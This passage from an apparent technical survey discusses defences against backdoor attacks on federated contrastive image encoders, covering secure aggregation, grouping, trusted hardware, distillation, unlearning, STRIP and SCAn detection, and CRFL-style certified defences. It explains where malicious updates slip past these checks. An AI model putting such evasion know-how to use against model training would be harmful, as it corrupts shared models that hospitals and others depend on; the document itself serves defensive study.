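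*Attack of the Tails* offers some support from supervised learning. Its attacks weakened on all five tasks when honest clients also held the unusual images with correct labels, but they stayed fairly strong when honest clients held half of those images. Random patches would probably help less because they only partly resemble the real trigger, and they wouldn't cover frequency triggers.

### Inspection and secure aggregation

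Inspection requires the server to have access to each upload, but an upload can reveal private information about a client's images. Some federated systems therefore use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that gives the server only the sum of the uploads.

Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose clients A, B and C have the updates 4, 1 and −2. A and B share the number 7, A and C share −3, and B and C share 5. The uploads are

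- $4 + 7 - 3 = 8$ from A;
- $1 - 7 + 5 = -1$ from B;
- $-2 + 3 - 5 = -4$ from C.

The secret numbers cancel, so the uploads add up to 3, the same as the real updates. Real systems do this for every parameter and choose the numbers so that each upload looks random. The server can still run FedAvg, which needs only the sum, but not Krum, FoolsGold or EmInspector, which compare clients.

One compromise is to sum the updates in groups and have the server inspect each group's average as if it came from one client. With 100 clients, five of them malicious, and random groups of ten, about 58% of groups contain no malicious client. But grouping hides malicious clients as well as honest ones. In the perpendicular model from before, with $D = \rho/2$, an individual malicious update's squared distance to the benign mean is 75% smaller than a benign update's. For a group of ten with one malicious member,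 the squared distance is only 7.5% smaller than for an all-benign group, which makes the malicious member much harder to detect with a test for overly central encoders. Smaller groups would make malicious clients easier to spot but protect honest clients less.

Another compromise keeps every update hidden but makes clients prove that it stays within a length limit. *RoFL* (2021) does this with cryptographic proofs. Such proofs would also help with centred clipping. Karimireddy and colleagues consider their rule compatible with secure aggregation, because one clipping step needs only the sum of the clipped differences. But if clients do the clipping themselves, a malicious client can skip it unless the server demands a proof. As with ordinary clipping, malicious updates of normal length still get through, so these proofs help mainly in very large systems.

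Trusted hardware could allow full inspection without exposing the uploads. The server would run EmInspector or a similar test inside a sealed part of its processor, which would decrypt the uploads, drop the suspicious ones and release only the average. The clients would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and such processors have had security flaws. Sealed hardware on the clients' machines could also certify that they trained with the prescribed loss. This would limit model-level attackers to data-level attacks, which were much less successful in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, but every client would need suitable hardware.

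### Cleaning and testing the finished encoder

Some malicious updates will probably get past any rule, so the server could also try to clean the encoder after training. In distillation, it trains a new encoder on clean images to reproduce the old encoder's embeddings. If $X$ is the set of clean images, it minimises

$$-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x;\theta_{\text{new}}),\,f(x;\theta_{\text{old}})\big)$$

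This loss has the same form as the attacker's clean-image term, but it copies the old encoder's ordinary behaviour into a new encoder that has never been trained on the trigger. The new encoder has to start from different parameters than the old one, because otherwise the loss is already at its minimum and training changes nothing.

Distillation needs a large and varied set of images. A few dozen inspection images are too few to train a new encoder to recognise ten classes, and a server with enough images for that might not have needed federated learning. The clients could distil the encoder together on their own images, but the malicious clients would take part again.

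Unlearning changes the existing encoder instead. If the server has reconstructed the trigger, it can train the encoder to give triggered images the same embeddings as their clean originals, which reverses the attacker's trigger term. This needs far fewer images, but its success depends on how accurate the reconstruction is. A server that discovers late in training that a client was malicious can also subtract that client's past updates, if it has stored them. The result would be imperfect because every later update started from an encoder that already contained the backdoor. Kuniyilh and Machacy describe the existing defences for contrastive learning, including unlearning, as largely heuristic and say they often fail against attackers who adapt.

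The mixing of triggered and ordinary features also makes cleaning difficult. Li and colleagues, who presented their study at the USENIX Security conference in 2024, looked for this mixing inside a SimCLR encoder as well as in its final embeddings. They cut off the encoder after different blocks of layers and trained a classifier on what remained:

| Last block kept | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
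|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, block 1 | 64.5% | 15.2% |
| Layer 3, block 2 | 72.1% | 54.2% |
| Layer 4, block 1 | 79.3% | 82.3% |
| Layer 4, block 2 (full encoder) | 83.1% | 86.4% |

The backdoor develops gradually along with the useful features, so no single layer contains it. Discarding the last two blocks lowers accuracy by eleven points, and the backdoor still succeeds 54% of the time.

The strength of the mixing varies by trigger. Li and colleagues tested SCAn, a defence that looks for classes whose embeddings appear to come from two different groups. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, it detected 76.7% of patch-triggered images in contrastive models and 85.5% in supervised ones. For frequency triggers, it detected 28.0% and 68.0%, respectively. Patch triggers may therefore be easier to remove as well as to detect.

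Cleaning also has to come after the last training round. In the toy model, if the server removes 90% of the backdoor but keeps training with the same malicious clients, the backdoor returns to above half strength within seven rounds.

People who build classifiers on the encoder can also test for backdoors. They know their task and have labelled images, but they don't know the trigger either. One test, STRIP, overlays other pictures on an incoming image and checks whether the prediction stays the same, which would suggest a trigger. Li and colleagues found it ineffective against contrastive backdoors with frequency triggers. With a threshold that flagged 1% of clean images, it flagged 1.1% of triggered ones.

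STRIP might do better against the three-term attack. That attack gives nearly all triggered images the same embedding whatever they show, so overlaying another picture may not change the prediction as long as the trigger remains visible. A hospital using a shared encoder could then catch the attack even if the server missed it.

### Certified defences

Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee rather than test results against known attacks. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proposed the first general certified defence against backdoors in federated learning. After each round, the server limits the length of the global model's parameter vector to $C$ and adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every parameter. After training, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final classifier and classifies each test image by a vote among their predictions.

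The certificate says that the vote's winner is the same as it would have been without the attack, provided that the attacker changed its training images by less than a radius $r$. For one attacker who attacks in a single round, followed by $k$ clean ones,

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{L\,p\,\gamma\,s\,\eta\,b}\ \sqrt{\frac{-\ln\!\big(1-(\sqrt{v_1}-\sqrt{v_2})^2\big)}{2\,\big(2\Phi(C/\sigma)-1\big)^{k}}}$$

where

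- $v_1$ and $v_2$ are cautious estimates of the vote shares of the two leading classes;
- $p$ is the attacker's weight in the average, and $\gamma$ the factor by which it scales its update;
- $s$ and $\eta$ are its number of training steps and learning rate, and $b$ is the share of its images that it altered;
- $L$ measures how strongly the gradient depends on the images, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

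The formula includes dilution, because halving the attacker's weight doubles the radius. More noise also increases the radius but lowers accuracy.

The clean rounds after the attack help only if $2\Phi(C/\sigma)-1$ is clearly below 1. At $C = 3\sigma$ it is still 0.997, although the noise vector in an encoder with ten million parameters would then be about 1,000 times as long as the whole parameter vector. Xie and colleagues observed a mild version of this problem when further training rounds didn't increase the largest radius they could certify.

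The proof also assumes a convex loss, and all the experiments used logistic regression, a single-layer classifier. *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) reports larger radii and better accuracy than CRFL, with 76.77% accuracy versus 71.60% in one setting with 20 clients. But its certificate also applies to a classifier's predictions.

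Part of the method could carry over to encoders if the server averaged the embeddings of the noisy copies instead of counting votes. If embeddings have length 1 and an attack shifts the parameters by a distance $\Delta$ before the server adds the noise, the averaged embedding of any image, triggered or not, moves by at most $\Delta/\sigma$. A downstream classifier fixed in advance would keep its prediction if the embedding were further than that from the decision boundary. In practice, the owner trains the classifier on embeddings from the same encoder, so the proof would also have to cover changes to the classifier.

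Limiting $\Delta$ is the harder part. CRFL's radius applies to an attacker who alters training images and then trains normally, apart from scaling the update. A model-level attacker can upload anything, so the server would have to rely on capping the length of updates. If the cap is 1 and a fifth of the clients are malicious, replacing their updates with honest ones could move the average by up to 0.4. To keep the embedding from moving by more than 0.1, the server would need to add noise with $\sigma = 4$ to every parameter. For ten million parameters, that noise would be over 12,000 times as long as the longest permitted update, and it would cover only one round. A useful certificate for encoders would therefore need a proof that doesn't treat all directions in parameter space as equally dangerous.

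Owners of downstream classifiers can't fill this gap by certifying their classifiers. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (2022) describes certified defences that calculate how much poisoning of the classifier's training data the prediction for each test image can withstand. This guarantee treats the encoder as fixed, so a classifier with a valid certificate can still inherit the encoder's backdoor.
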